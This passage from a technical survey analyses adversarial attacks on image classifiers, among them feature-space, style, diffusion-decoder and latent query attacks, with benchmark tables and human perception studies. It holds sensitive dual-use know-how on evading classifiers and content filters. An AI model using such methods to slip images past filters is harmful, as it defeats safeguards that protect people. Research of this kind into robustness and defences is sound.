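A percentage of an activation's range is still a poor measure of how large a change is. An activation that normally stays between 0 and 10 might reach 1,000 on one unusual image, and 1% of its range would then be as wide as its entire normal range. The barrier method therefore bounds the change in percentiles, which limits how unusual an activation may become. On an undefended ResNet-50, one version of this attack produced images with an average L2 change of 7.88, compared with 10.81 for a pixel attack that fooled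 the network with similar confidence. But its largest change to any single value was more than twice the pixel attack's, so success rates under the two kinds of bound are hard to compare.

### Matching another image's features

The attacks most directly comparable with PGD keep its pixel bound and differ only in computing the loss inside the network. One example is the 2015 feature-matching attack by Sabour, Cao and colleagues, published in *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations* (2016). It minimises ‖g(x′) − g(x_t)‖, where x_t is the target image. If the match were perfect, the later layers would receive the same input for both images and give them the same label. A close match usually produces the same label too, unless the target lies near a decision boundary.

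The gradient is no harder to compute than PGD's. For half the squared distance, it is

Jᵀ(g(x′) − g(x_t)),

where J contains the slope of every activation with respect to every brightness value. One backward pass computes this product without ever writing out J.

Neither formula contains a class label or h (the later layers), so an attacker who knows only the early layers can run the full attack. This could matter when a company builds a private classifier on top of a published network. The attacker then has white-box access to the early layers and black-box access to the rest, a case the usual two categories don't describe well.

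### LAFEAT and defences that hide the output gradient

*LAFEAT* (Yu, Gao and Xu, 2021) uses class labels instead of the target image that feature matching needs. It attaches a small classifier to an intermediate block of the victim model, trains it to predict the class from that block's activations, and runs PGD on the small classifier's loss. The attack changes only pixels, within the usual L∞ bound, and counts as a success only if the victim model itself misclassifies the image.

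Attacking intermediate features works when damage to the early features spreads through the rest of the network. Yu and colleagues ran a ten-step attack on the 17th convolutional layer of an ordinary WideResNet. For CIFAR-10 photographs of aeroplanes, the activations differed increasingly from their normal values in later layers, and the network gave the wrong label.

The LAFEAT paper then tested seven published defences, all of which had reported high accuracy under PGD. It compared 100 steps of PGD against the final output with 100 steps against each of the last several blocks. Several of the defences did far worse when the attack targeted an inner block, and even images built against fairly early blocks often fooled the final output. The full LAFEAT attack targets a weighted combination of the added classifiers and the victim model's own output. It also uses momentum, a shrinking step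 size and repeated runs with different target classes.

The output loss measures exactly what the attacker wants to change, but its gradient can mislead PGD, so a loss on an inner block can help. These defences use special training losses, several of which are meant to make the output change slowly around each training image. Yu and colleagues point out that a flat output loss does not imply flat features. By training a new classifier on an inner block, the attacker bypasses the later layers and any masking that happens there.

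Yu and colleagues' comparison with plain PGD probably overstates the benefit of attacking features, because an attacker can also get around some gradient masking by choosing a better output loss, such as DLR. On a public CIFAR-10 leaderboard for TRADES, a well-known form of adversarial training, LAFEAT only matched the best result then listed. Yu and colleagues report that it was the strongest attack on a wide range of other defences and needed much less computation than competing attacks. These results, along with the Latent Attack's near-ties with PGD, suggest that inner losses help most against networks whose output gradient is unreliable. Against ordinary adversarial training, their main benefit may be speed.

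Sabour et al. and Kumari et al. published gradient attacks on latent features years before LAFEAT, although *Beyond Vulnerabilities* credits LAFEAT with pioneering them. LAFEAT's contribution was to train new classifiers on the features and combine them with the original classifier's output.

### Attacking a surrogate's features

A black-box attacker has to compute the loss on a surrogate. The surrogate's output gradient is usually usable, but the attack can overfit to that one network. *FDA Feature Disruptive Attack* (2019) raises a related concern that output losses in general change the label but have an unclear effect on the underlying features. If different networks recognise a dog from similar features, an attack that destroys those features should fool more of them.

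Early attacks of this type simply made the activations as different as possible from the original ones. That spends much of the perturbation on activations that have nothing to do with the label. The Feature Importance-aware Attack (FIA) instead gives each activation aₖ a weight wₖ and minimises

w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … .

Each activation's weight is the slope of the true class's score with respect to that activation, averaged over many copies of the image with random pixels masked out. The averaging is meant to cancel slopes that depend on incidental details and keep those tied to the object. Suppose three activations are 5, 3 and 2, with weights of 0.6, −0.2 and 0. Their weighted sum is 2.4. Lowering the first activation to 2 and raising the second to 4 reduces the sum to 0.4, while changing the third would not affect it.

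An important feature can have a slope of zero, though. Suppose a feature adds one point to the dog score for each unit of activation up to 4, and nothing beyond that. At an activation of 10, its slope is zero, even though it contributes 4 points to the score. The Neuron Attribution-based Attack (NAA) deals with this by following a path from a blank image to the real one and adding up each activation's contribution along the way. In the example, the feature would get credit for all 4 points. NAA then suppresses the activations with large positive contributions.

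### Results by victim

In *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) tested more than a hundred transfer attacks under common settings. The untargeted results below used an ordinary ResNet-50 as the surrogate, ε = 16/255, ten steps and 1,000 ImageNet-style images. The success rate is the share of all images that the victim model mislabels. MI-FGSM uses the output loss and is the benchmark's default base for feature attacks, so comparing it with FIA and NAA comes close to isolating the effect of the loss. The other two columns show the benchmark's strongest feature attacks, BFA and P2FA.

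| Victim | MI-FGSM | FIA | NAA | BFA | P2FA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (the surrogate) | 99.9% | 98.0% | 84.7% | 98.4% | 100.0% |
| VGG-16 | 57.9% | 71.2% | 61.6% | 94.1% | 97.9% |
| MobileNet-v2 | 53.4% | 65.8% | 58.6% | 92.3% | 97.6% |
| Inception-v3 | 37.4% | 40.2% | 38.2% | 84.8% | 84.0% |
| ViT | 14.5% | 12.6% | 19.5% | 52.7% | 43.7% |
| PiT | 22.5% | 19.9% | 29.6% | 73.2% | 64.9% |
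| Visformer and Swin (average) | 27.2% | 33.2% | 37.8% | 84.1% | 84.6% |

The first row shows the white-box attack, where the target is the network the attack was built on, and the feature losses bring no benefit there. NAA fails on about 15% of the images where MI-FGSM succeeds, but it does better than MI-FGSM against every other network.

FIA beats MI-FGSM by 12 to 13 points on VGG-16 and MobileNet-v2, which are convolutional networks like the surrogate, but by only about three on Inception-v3. It does slightly worse than MI-FGSM on the transformers ViT and PiT, although with 1,000 images those differences are close to what chance could produce. NAA makes small gains on the convolutional networks and larger ones on the transformers. Which attack is better therefore depends on the victim model, although BlackboxBench rates NAA as the best of its feature attacks overall.

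The choice of weights matters more than the decision to use features. BFA keeps FIA's basic loss but computes the weights from images produced partway through an attack on the surrogate. These weights are meant to suppress features that only the surrogate uses and strengthen those that other networks share. BFA's success rate on ViT is more than four times FIA's. P2FA repeatedly changes the most important activations directly and then searches for pixels that reproduce them, which is the same basic plan as the Latent Attack. That plan gave a white-box attacker almost no gain against robust networks, but when P2FA applies it to a surrogate, the resulting images fool VGG-16 almost every time.

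Attacks can also achieve high transfer rates without a feature loss. OPS, which applies random transformations and perturbations while computing its gradients, fooled ViT on 90.6% of images, compared with 52.7% for BFA. Wang and colleagues warn against ranking attacks from different categories this way, since an attacker can often combine them, and averaging many gradients takes more computation.

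One of the benchmark's adversarially trained victim networks mislabelled 40.6% of images under MI-FGSM, 41.1% under FIA and 44.6% under BFA. Most of these errors are probably on images that the network gets wrong without any attack, since the benchmark counts every wrong label. Even a plain iterative attack without momentum, which fooled ViT only 7.5% of the time, reached 39.7% on this network. The feature losses in FIA and BFA seem to have added at most a few percentage points.

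### Targeted attacks

Wang and colleagues' results for targeted attacks are mixed. Feature space FineTuning (FFT), which strengthens features of the target class and suppresses those of the original, succeeded 97.3% of the time on the surrogate model, compared with 57.2% for Logit Attack, which raises the target class's score directly. On the seven other undefended victim models, FFT averaged 9.2% and Logit Attack 14.6%. Wang and colleagues nonetheless conclude that changing intermediate representations consistently works better than changing the output scores.

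Clean Feature Mixup (CFM) averaged 47.6% on the same seven victims. It randomly mixes features from other, unaltered images into the surrogate's layers while computing the gradient, so the perturbation has to work despite the interference. This mixing may explain CFM's success better than the fact that it operates on features. BFA, which was strong in untargeted attacks, averaged only 3.7%. An untargeted attack can succeed by destroying the features of the original class, but a targeted attack also has to build up the features of one particular class.

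### Why feature attacks need a larger bound

BlackboxBench tests transfer attacks at different values of ε. For most methods, success rises with ε at about the same rate. FIA and NAA are much more sensitive to ε. They are among the strongest attacks when ε is large, but their success rates fall more than those of the other methods when it is small.

Zheng and colleagues attribute this to the kind of change these attacks make. An attack on the output loss can push an image into the nearest wrong class using noise with no recognizable pattern. FIA and NAA are designed to weaken the features that identify the object and strengthen unimportant ones, which takes a larger change. In one example, at ε = 0.01 (about 2.5/255), an output-loss attack using LGV's surrogates turned a photo of a dam into a "groyne", a similar-looking barrier built out from a shore. FIA and NAA failed at the same ε, and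 a map of the pixels that most influenced the victim still highlighted the dam. At ε = 0.04 (about 10/255), the maps for both attacks highlighted other parts of the image.

The change in ranking fits the explanation, though a single photo can't establish it. Very close to an image, the victim's loss rises roughly in proportion to the size of the perturbation. If each attack perturbed the image in one fixed direction, the attack with the better direction would lead at every small ε. A lead that appears only at larger bounds suggests either that the features are disrupted only by a substantial change, or that the two kinds of attack succeed on different images.

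The loss on intermediate features may not itself cause the strong dependence on ε. Two other attacks, DRA and IAA, show the same dependence, but they work by modifying the surrogate. According to Zheng and colleagues, FIA, NAA, DRA and IAA all make the image look less like its true class instead of adding irregular noise.

The gains in Wang and colleagues' benchmark were measured at ε = 16/255, well above the bound at which FIA and NAA began to work on the dam. At 4/255, the usual bound for robust ImageNet models, an attacker who has only a surrogate model might do better with the ordinary output loss than with a feature loss.

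## Changing an image through an encoder or generator, with gradients

The attacks on intermediate features mostly kept the image within a pixel bound, but attacks that change an image's code and decode the result often drop that bound. When the attacker has the victim's weights, these decoded images can fool even classifiers that adversarial training has made resistant to small pixel changes. However, they may differ from the original by far more than 8/255, and people often notice the difference.

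### Changing the style of an image

*Towards Feature Space Adversarial Attack* uses a method from style transfer, which redraws a photograph in the manner of a painting. Its encoder is the first part of VGG-19, a network already trained to classify images. The encoder outputs channels, each a grid of activations showing where in the picture some pattern occurs. Style transfer treats the mean μ and standard deviation σ of each channel as the image's style, and the arrangement of its activations as the image's content.

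The attacker replaces every activation B in a channel with

B′ = s · (B − μ) + m · μ,

choosing one s and one m for each channel. In untargeted attacks, both must lie between 2/3 and 1.5. Suppose a channel has the activations 2, 4 and 6, with a mean of 4. With s = 1.5 and m = 1.25, they become 2, 5 and 8. The pattern is now stronger and varies more, but it is still weakest and strongest in the same places. On ImageNet, the encoder's output has 512 channels, so the attacker has only 1,024 numbers to choose, compared with 150,528 brightness values in a pixel attack.

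A separate decoder turns the changed activations into an image. It is trained on the content of one picture combined with the means and standard deviations of another from the same class, and learns to produce an image with both. This assumes that two pictures of the same class differ only in style, although two dogs can also differ in pose and breed. The encoder and decoder stay fixed during the attack. The attacker uses the victim's gradient to adjust s and m, with a penalty if the decoded image's activations stray from the intended ones.

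### Style changes and PGD on the same classifiers

The paper tested the style attack and PGD on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, against ResNet-18 networks that differed only in their training. PGD had a bound of 4/255, half the bound used in the pixel-based adversarial training.

| Training | Clean accuracy | PGD success | Style attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.1% | 99.6% | 100% |
| Adversarial, pixel changes | 78.1% | 44.2% | 94.0% |
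| Adversarial, style changes | 82.4% | 92.7% | 73.3% |

A white-box attacker gains almost nothing from changing style on the ordinary network, because PGD already succeeds there. On the network hardened against pixel changes, the style attack succeeds more than twice as often as PGD. Training on style changes gives some protection against style attacks but little against PGD.

Published defences gave similar results. Two adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models kept 41.4% and 54.0% accuracy under PGD, but 7.1% and 8.6% under the style attack. A hardened ImageNet model kept 12.5% accuracy under untargeted PGD and 1.25% under the style attack. Encoding and decoding the images without changing their style barely affected accuracy on any of these models, so the style changes caused the errors.

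However, the decoder accounts for much of the pixel distance. The table gives average distances from the original images for one of the CIFAR-10 models and the ImageNet model, with brightness scaled from 0 to 1.

| Data | Change | Largest pixel change | Pixel L2 | Feature L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | PGD | 0.03 | 1.51 | 41.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | Decoder alone | 0.19 | 1.85 | 25.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | Style attack | 0.27 | 4.08 | 43.4 |
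| ImageNet | PGD | 0.03 | 9.24 | 227 |
| ImageNet | Decoder alone | 0.88 | 44.67 | 214 |
| ImageNet | Style attack | 0.86 | 54.89 | 236 |

On ImageNet, reconstruction alone moves an image almost five times as far as PGD does. If the style change is orthogonal to the reconstruction error, its L2 norm is about 32, more than three times PGD's.

The paper emphasises that the two attacks produce similar feature distances. These distances are computed after subtracting each channel's mean and dividing by its standard deviation, which removes what the style attack changes. With a perfect decoder, the style attack's feature distance would be zero however strong the style change was. The similar distances therefore suggest that the style attack disturbs an image's content about as much as PGD does, but they don't show that its total change to the features is small.

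In a study, 110 people saw pairs of images, each an original and its restyled version, for three seconds per pair and chose the more realistic one. They chose the restyled image 41.9% of the time on average across a range of strengths, where 50% would mean they couldn't tell the difference. At the full factor of 1.5, which the untargeted attacks used, they chose it about 36% of the time.

### Bounding content instead of style

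*Bounded Adversarial Attack on Deep Content Features* (Xu, Tao and Zhang, 2022) targets content features rather than style. The attack limits changes in activations with percentile bounds and a barrier penalty. It needs no decoder, and the activations it bounds can belong to a second network instead of the victim.

They compared it with BIM, which is PGD without a random start, on an adversarially trained ResNet-152. An attack counted as successful only if the true label dropped out of the model's top five. With changes to each pixel value limited to about 10/255, BIM succeeded on 58% of images with an average L2 change of 14.5. The mildest content attack succeeded on 61% with an L2 change of 6.7, but its largest change to a single pixel value was 0.11, almost three times BIM's.

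Since the two norms disagree, it is more useful to compare attacks that people find equally hard to spot. Xu and colleagues showed participants pairs of real and attacked images and asked which looked unreal. A stronger version of the content attack passed as real 36% of the time and succeeded on 97% of images. The style attack and BIM, with BIM's bound reduced to about 5/255, passed about as often but succeeded on 66% and 37% of images. At this level of visibility, a white-box attacker facing a model hardened against pixel attacks succeeds much more often by limiting the change in features rather than in pixels.

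### Why training on small pixel changes may not help

Adversarial training on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255 uses attacked images that are at most 1.74 away from the originals in L2 distance, while the style attack's images were 4.08 away on average.

Suppose a classifier separates robins from sparrows by the average redness of the picture, and a typical robin is 0.10 above the boundary. A pixel attacker with ε = 8/255 can lower the average by only about 0.03, so training on such attacks does little to reduce the model's reliance on redness. An attacker who can lower the redness of the whole picture by 0.15 then succeeds easily.

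Pixel training may increase a model's reliance on such features. A faint texture with an amplitude of 0.02 is useless to a model if an attacker can erase it within the bound, so training pushes the model towards larger patterns. Dunn, Hanu and colleagues (2020) found evidence of this in *Evaluating Robustness to Context-Sensitive Feature Perturbations of Different Granularities*, using the image generator BigGAN. They changed the activations in its early layers, which control coarse features such as the shape of an object, or in its later layers, which control textures and edges. In one example, the classifier's label for an image of a volcano changed to "goldfish" after changes at all layers darkened the sky and added erupting lava.

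The table gives the average size of the change that produced a randomly chosen wrong label, so a higher number means a more robust model. Dunn and colleagues scaled each activation by how much it normally varies. Numbers can be compared within a column but not between columns.

| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Early layers (coarse) | Middle layers | Late layers (fine) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-50 | 76.2% | 89 | 4.2 | 7.4 |
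| ResNet-50 trained on L2 attacks | 57.9% | 33 | 21 | 141 |
| ResNet-50 trained on L∞ attacks | 55.5% | 29 | 22 | 102 |
| Ordinary EfficientNet-B4 | 85.2% | 97 | 22 | 24 |

The two pixel-hardened networks were more robust than the ordinary ResNet-50 to changes in fine features, which had to be 14 to 19 times as large to fool them, but less robust to changes in coarse features, which had to be only about a third as large.

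Dunn and colleagues suggest that the hardened networks depend more on coarse features because training made them ignore fine ones. Another possible explanation is that these networks are less accurate. Across the four models, robustness to coarse changes rises with clean accuracy, and a less accurate classifier may have its decision boundaries closer to the images it gets right. Four models aren't enough to distinguish between the two explanations. On MNIST, pixel training did not affect robustness to coarse changes.

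The search also doesn't always find the smallest change. An attacker who can change all the layers should never need a larger change than one restricted to the middle layers, but on three of the four classifiers the all-layer attack needed a larger change on average, about 36 compared with 21 or 22. The differences between hardened and ordinary ResNets are bigger than this gap, so the overall pattern probably holds.

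### Passing a gradient through a decoder

More recent attacks use the decoder of Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator. The decoder is half of a variational autoencoder (VAE), in which one network, the encoder, compresses an image into a code and another, the decoder, reconstructs the image from that code. The code for a 256-by-256-pixel image has 4,096 numbers, compared with 196,608 brightness values in the image itself.

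If the decoder D turns a code z into the image x′ = D(z), the gradient of the loss with respect to the code is

∇_z L = Jᵀ ∇_x′ L,

where J contains the slope of every brightness value with respect to every number in the code. The attacker computes the pixel gradient as in PGD and continues the same backward pass through the decoder. Without the victim's weights, the attacker can use a surrogate's gradient or search the code with queries.

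The decoder also filters the gradient. Suppose raising one number in the code by 1 raises one pixel by 2 and lowers its neighbour by 1. If the loss has slopes of 0.3 and 0.1 with respect to the two pixels, its slope with respect to the code is 2 × 0.3 − 1 × 0.1 = 0.5. If the pixel slopes are 0.1 and 0.2, the slope with respect to the code is zero. An attacker who changes pixels directly could still raise the loss by brightening both, but changing this number in the code can't brighten both at once. Decoders often can't easily produce fine noise that works against only one network, which may be why attacks through decoders transfer well.

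A full diffusion model removes noise from a code in many steps, then decodes the result into an image. To attack an existing photo, the attacker first runs the denoising steps in reverse to find a noisy code that leads back to the photo, then changes that code. The exact gradient has to pass through every denoising step, which makes the backward pass longer, and storing the activations from all the steps takes a lot of memory.

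ACA, from *Content-based Unrestricted Adversarial Attack* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2023), avoids this with a "skip gradient". It takes the gradient at the end of the denoising, multiplies it by a constant and applies it to the noisy code at the start, as if the steps in between only rescaled the code. Gradient checkpointing is an exact alternative that stores some activations and recomputes the rest during the backward pass, which saves memory but takes longer.

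### Success on the surrogate and on other models

Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared ACA with their own attack, APA, in *Enhancing Diffusion-based Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks via Adversary Preferences Alignment*. APA first fine-tunes a small set of added weights so that the diffusion model keeps reproducing the original photo even when the noisy code changes. It then changes the code to raise the surrogate's loss. The APA-SG version uses the skip gradient, and the APA-GC version uses checkpointing.

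The experiments used 1,000 ImageNet images and ten undefended classifiers, with no limit on pixel changes. The success rate is the share of all images that a model misclassifies, which averaged about 7% before any attack.

| Attack | White-box, ResNet-50 | Transfer to nine others | White-box, ViT-B | Transfer to nine others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACA | 88.3% | 59.5% | 87.7% | 58.7% |
| APA-SG | 99.6% | 75.3% | 99.2% | 66.2% |
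| APA-GC | 99.7% | 88.0% | 98.4% | 74.8% |

ACA fails on about 12% of images even on the model that supplies its gradients, where PGD almost never fails. The skip gradient can't be the whole reason, since APA-SG also uses it and nearly always succeeds. DiffAttack, which changes a diffusion model's code while trying to preserve the picture's layout, also fails on some images on its surrogate. In a separate test, it succeeded on 92.7% of images on its ResNet-50 surrogate and averaged 45.9% on eight other models.

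White-box success predicts transfer poorly here. When Jiang and colleagues averaged APA's gradient over images from intermediate denoising steps, white-box success fell from 96.8% to 92.1%, but transfer success rose from 48.3% to 62.4%. The two complete versions of APA, APA-SG and APA-GC, have nearly equal white-box success rates on ResNet-50, but APA-GC transfers much better. Its exact gradient may explain the difference, but it also uses 10 denoising steps, while APA-SG uses 50.

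Jiang and colleagues also tested transfer from an ordinary ViT-B to an adversarially trained one. ACA succeeded on 51.1% of images and APA-GC on 42.1%, while the adversarially trained model misclassified 8.4% without an attack. Djilani and colleagues found that, with ordinary surrogates and a bound of 4/255, none of the transfer attacks they tested exceeded 3% success on robust models. Adversarial training on pixel changes still helped somewhat against APA-GC, which averaged 74.8% success on the undefended models.

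### Latent Transfer Attack and its pixel bound

*Latent Transfer Attack* (LTA; Shaar, Shaulov and colleagues, 2026) encodes an image with Stable Diffusion's VAE and changes the code over 150 steps, without running the denoising process. It tries to keep the decoded image within a pixel bound of 16/255. At each step, it averages the surrogate's loss over four randomly resized and cropped copies of the decoded image. Every ten steps, it blurs the change to the code to remove fine artefacts.

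LTA penalizes changes beyond its pixel bound of 16/255 but doesn't enforce the bound. The penalty is ten times the average excess over all brightness values. If every value exceeded the bound by 10/255, the penalty would be only about 0.4, and the classification loss can easily rise by more than that.

LTA's image quality figures show that it exceeds the bound of 16/255. Shaar and colleagues report a peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which for brightness values from 0 to 1 is −10 · log₁₀ of the mean squared change. If no value in an image changed by more than 16/255, its PSNR would be at least 24.05 decibels. LTA averages 22.26, which corresponds to a typical change of almost 20/255. Encoding and decoding alone gives 25.98, or a typical change of nearly 13/255, so reconstruction accounts for much of the change the bound allows. LTA therefore outperforms bounded pixel attacks partly because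 it changes images more.

The table shows results with ResNet-50 as the surrogate. GI-FGSM is a pixel attack with momentum, and P2FA is the feature attack that transferred well to convolutional networks. The transfer column leaves out the surrogate, which Shaar and colleagues include in their averages. The last column comes from a study in which eight people judged whether single images were original or modified. They judged 91.5% of unaltered images to be original.

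| Attack | White-box success | Average on eight other models | Judged original |
|---|---|---|---|
| GI-FGSM | 100.0% | 46.2% | 19.2% |
| P2FA | 100.0% | 81.3% | 11.5% |
| DiffAttack | 92.7% | 45.9% | 57.0% |
| LTA | 100.0% | 88.7% | 19.0% |

LTA's advantage is largest on transformers. It fooled ViT-B/16 on 71.3% of images, compared with 49.5% for BFA, the next best attack. Its changes are mostly smooth and coarse, so they also survive defences that try to clean the image. Against DiffPure, which adds noise to an image and removes it with a diffusion model, LTA succeeded 63.9% of the time, compared with 35.5% for DiffAttack, the next best attack.

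The ranking changes if an attack must also go unnoticed by people to count as a success. If the images in the user study are typical and fooling a model is independent of fooling a person, about 26% of DiffAttack's images would fool both, compared with 17% for LTA and 9% for each of the other two attacks. These estimates are rough because the study had only eight participants.

### Do people accept the images?

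*SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025) is a much larger study of six attacks that don't limit how much pixels can change. Three change colours and three use diffusion models. The researchers tested them on an adversarially trained ResNet-50, using 2,966 ImageNet photos that the model classified correctly with high confidence.

The study counted answers from the 346 participants who passed tests of colour vision, comprehension and attention. Each rated 50 real photos and 50 successful adversarial images from a single attack, on a scale from −2 ("definitely modified") to +2 ("definitely real").

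| Attack | Type | Success rate | Average rating, attacked | Average rating, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemanticAdv | colour | 14.2% | −1.06 | 0.92 |
| cAdv | colour | 30.8% | −1.67 | 0.92 |
| Natural Color Fool | colour | 92.2% | −1.69 | 1.03 |
| DiffAttack | diffusion | 45.2% | −1.39 | 1.00 |
| AdvPP | diffusion | 8.1% | −0.52 | 0.59 |
| ACA | diffusion | 42.8% | −1.16 | 0.72 |

Fazlija and colleagues counted an attack as imperceptible if the average ratings of its images and of the real photos were within 0.2 points of each other. No attack met this threshold, and the smallest gap was 1.1 points, for AdvPP, which rarely fooled the classifier. Natural Color Fool fooled it most often and had the largest gap, at 2.7 points.

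DiffAttack's poor rating seems to conflict with the LTA study, where people took 57% of its images for originals. The difference may come partly from the victim model. The LTA study attacked an ordinary network, whereas Fazlija and colleagues used a pixel-hardened one, which they suggest forces attackers to make more obvious changes. If so, pixel training offers some protection that success rates don't measure, because the attacks that still succeed are easier for people to spot.

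Automatic measures of image quality were a poor substitute for the participants' judgments. A combined score from eight such measures ranked Natural Color Fool best and ACA worst, although participants had found Natural Color Fool's images the least convincing. Jiang and colleagues assess APA's visual quality with automatic scores and selected examples, so it is unclear how often people would accept its images.

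An attacker trying to get a banned picture past a filter may not mind if viewers notice odd colours, as long as they can still see what the picture shows. SCOOTER's participants judged whether an image looked modified but didn't name the object in it, so their answers don't show whether the object was still recognisable. This matters most for ACA, whose images only vaguely resemble the originals, according to Fazlija and colleagues. Some of the classifier's new labels for those images may therefore be correct.

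Dunn and colleagues had five people vote on what each image showed, and counted a perturbed image as a success only if the majority still saw the original class. They also checked the generator's images before perturbing them. For each combination of classifier and layers, they rejected 53 of about 192 images, more than a quarter, because most judges didn't see the intended object.

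## Searching a latent space with queries

An attacker who has neither the victim's gradients nor a good surrogate can search the latent codes of an image generator. The attacker changes a code slightly, decodes it into an image, sends the image to the victim and checks the scores. A code holds far fewer numbers than an image, so the same number of queries should give a better estimate of the gradient. Chen and colleagues tested this by moving six score-based pixel attacks into the latent space of Stable Diffusion. With a few hundred queries per image, the best of them fooled most undefended classifiers on most images. However, older attacks that keep a pixel bound show that a small code helps only if it can express changes that fool the victim.

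### Queries between denoising steps

Chen and colleagues used 20 denoising steps and put the queries between the last of them:

1. Encode the photo and run the last five denoising steps in reverse. This gives a noisier code that leads back to the photo.
2. Run a score-based attack on the code, with at most Q queries. Each query decodes a candidate code and sends the picture to the victim. Change each number in the code by at most 0.1.
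3. Run one denoising step, with the photo's true class as the prompt.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the five denoising steps are done, with a last search after the final one.
5. Decode the code and submit the image.

The attacker searches six times per image with up to Q queries per search, so Q = 60 allows 360 queries per image and Q = 120 allows 720. Each search stops as soon as the victim model mislabels a candidate. The denoising then continues and can undo the success, because the prompt pulls the image back towards its true class.

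The test used 1,000 ImageNet images and eleven undefended classifiers, whose accuracy averaged 89.4% before any attack. The table gives their average accuracy after each attack, so lower figures mean a stronger attack. Bandits is the attack from *Prior Convictions* that carries information from one step to the next. ZOsignSGD resembles NES, but it compares each noisy code with the current code rather than a mirrored one.

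| Attack on the code | Accuracy after 360 queries | Accuracy after 720 queries |
|---|---|---|
| ZOsignSGD | 21.3% | 12.1% |
| SignHunter | 22.5% | 14.3% |
| NES | 24.2% | 12.6% |
| Bandits | 26.6% | 16.7% |
| Square Attack | 37.7% | 24.1% |
| SimBA | 79.6% | 70.8% |

An accuracy of 12.1% corresponds to a success rate of about 86% on the images that the attacked models classified correctly before the attack. The strongest transfer attack, APA-GC, reduced accuracy to 17.7%. None of the six query attacks reduced it further with 360 queries, but four did with 720.

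The comparison is somewhat unfair to APA-GC, because its 17.7% is an average over many surrogates. An attacker who knew which surrogate suited each victim would probably do better. APA-GC also needs no queries, although it takes longer to run. On one graphics card it took 83 seconds per image with ResNet-50 as the surrogate, while ZOsignSGD took 12 seconds for 720 queries to the same network.

### Why a smaller space helps NES

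A gradient estimate from n random directions in d dimensions has an expected squared cosine of n/d with the true gradient. Stable Diffusion encodes an image of 256 by 256 pixels as 4,096 numbers, 48 times fewer than the image contains, so for the same number of directions the typical cosine is about seven times (√48) as high in the latent space. With 100 directions, it is about 0.16 in the latent space and 0.023 in pixel space, where an attacker would need 4,800 directions to reach 0.16. The size of the code is proportional to the size of the image, so the factor of 48 also holds for other image sizes.

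The rule may also explain why ZOsignSGD beats NES at 360 queries. Both use about 30 queries per gradient estimate, but NES uses them in pairs, so it measures only 15 directions to ZOsignSGD's 30. In 4,096 dimensions, that gives typical cosines with the true gradient of 0.061 for NES and 0.086 for ZOsignSGD. At 720 queries the two attacks differ by only half a point, little more than the variation between repeated runs.

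A higher cosine doesn't guarantee a stronger attack, though. The n/d rule describes how well the estimate matches the gradient with respect to the code. That gradient may be small if the decoder can't produce the changes the victim model is most sensitive to, and then following it accurately won't raise the loss much.

### Why Square Attack loses its lead

In pixel space, Square Attack is the best of the random-search attacks and needs far fewer queries than NES. In the latent space, the classifier kept almost twice as much accuracy after 720 queries of Square Attack as after 720 queries of NES. Chen and colleagues observe that the strongest attacks change every number in the latent code with each query, while Square Attack changes one patch and SimBA changes a single number.

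The small change SimBA can make with 60 queries explains its result. It can change at most 60 of 4,096 numbers by 0.1 each, a total L2 change of 0.77, while ZOsignSGD can change all of them by 0.1, for a total of 6.4.

Square Attack probably fooled the victim classifiers less often than ZOsignSGD because its changes pointed in worse directions, not because they were smaller. At 360 queries, its finished images differed from the originals by a typical 18.4/255 per brightness value, slightly more than the 17.5/255 for ZOsignSGD.

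A likely reason is that Square Attack has less to gain from a smaller space. In pixel space, it already exploits the similarity of neighbouring gradients by changing whole patches together, whereas NES searches each brightness value separately. An encoder removes much of the repetition between neighbouring pixels, which leaves NES fewer values to search. The encoder may also make neighbouring gradients less similar, so changing a patch of the code together would help less. Measuring how similar neighbouring gradients are in the code would test this inference.

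The settings could also matter, because Chen and colleagues took them from the pixel benchmark of Zheng and colleagues, and they may suit some attacks better than others in the latent space. Chen and colleagues also didn't run the six pixel attacks on the same victims with 360 and 720 queries, so the reversal rests on comparing rankings from different studies.

### Results by victim

The first two columns of numbers show accuracy after the ZOsignSGD attack, averaged over three runs. The last column shows accuracy after APA-GC. MLP-Mixers split an image into patches, as transformers do, but combine them with simple fixed layers.

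| Victim | Type | 360 queries | 720 queries | APA-GC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | convolutional | 10.8% | 5.0% | 12.4% |
| VGG-19 | convolutional | 16.4% | 8.5% | 14.5% |
| MobileNet-v2 | convolutional | 18.1% | 9.5% | 11.9% |
| ResNet-50 | convolutional | 21.8% | 10.9% | 12.8% |
| ConvNeXt | convolutional | 35.7% | 22.3% | 24.0% |
| ViT-B | transformer | 24.2% | 13.4% | 21.0% |
| DeiT-S | transformer | 24.6% | 14.1% | 17.0% |
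| DeiT-B | transformer | 30.1% | 18.5% | 22.5% |
| Swin-B | transformer | 33.8% | 22.0% | 21.2% |
| Mixer-B | MLP-Mixer | 10.0% | 4.4% | 17.4% |
| Mixer-L | MLP-Mixer | 9.9% | 4.5% | 19.5% |

Zheng and colleagues found a similar pattern for pixel attacks. ConvNeXt and the transformers are harder to fool than the older convolutional networks, and ConvNeXt is about as hard to fool as Swin-B. Network type is again a poor predictor of robustness, since ConvNeXt keeps more than twice as much accuracy as ResNet-50 although both are convolutional. The victim models also differ in training and in how many images they classified correctly before the attack.

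Much of the query attack's average advantage over APA-GC comes from its results on the two Mixers. ZOsignSGD with 720 queries leads by an average of 5.6 points across all eleven victims. Excluding the Mixers, the average lead is 3.7 points, and APA-GC does slightly better on Swin-B. Queries seem to help most where attacks from other networks transfer badly.

In pixel tests at ε = 4/255, Square Attack failed more often on Inception-v3 than on ResNet-50. The order reversed in the latent space, where 360 queries of Square Attack left Inception-v3 with 21.6% accuracy and ResNet-50 with 38.3%. Part of the reason may be that Inception-v3 takes larger images, which give a pixel attacker more values to search. The size of the latent code depends on the generator's image, so larger classifier inputs do not necessarily make the latent search harder.

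### More queries, a larger bound and the missing pixel limit

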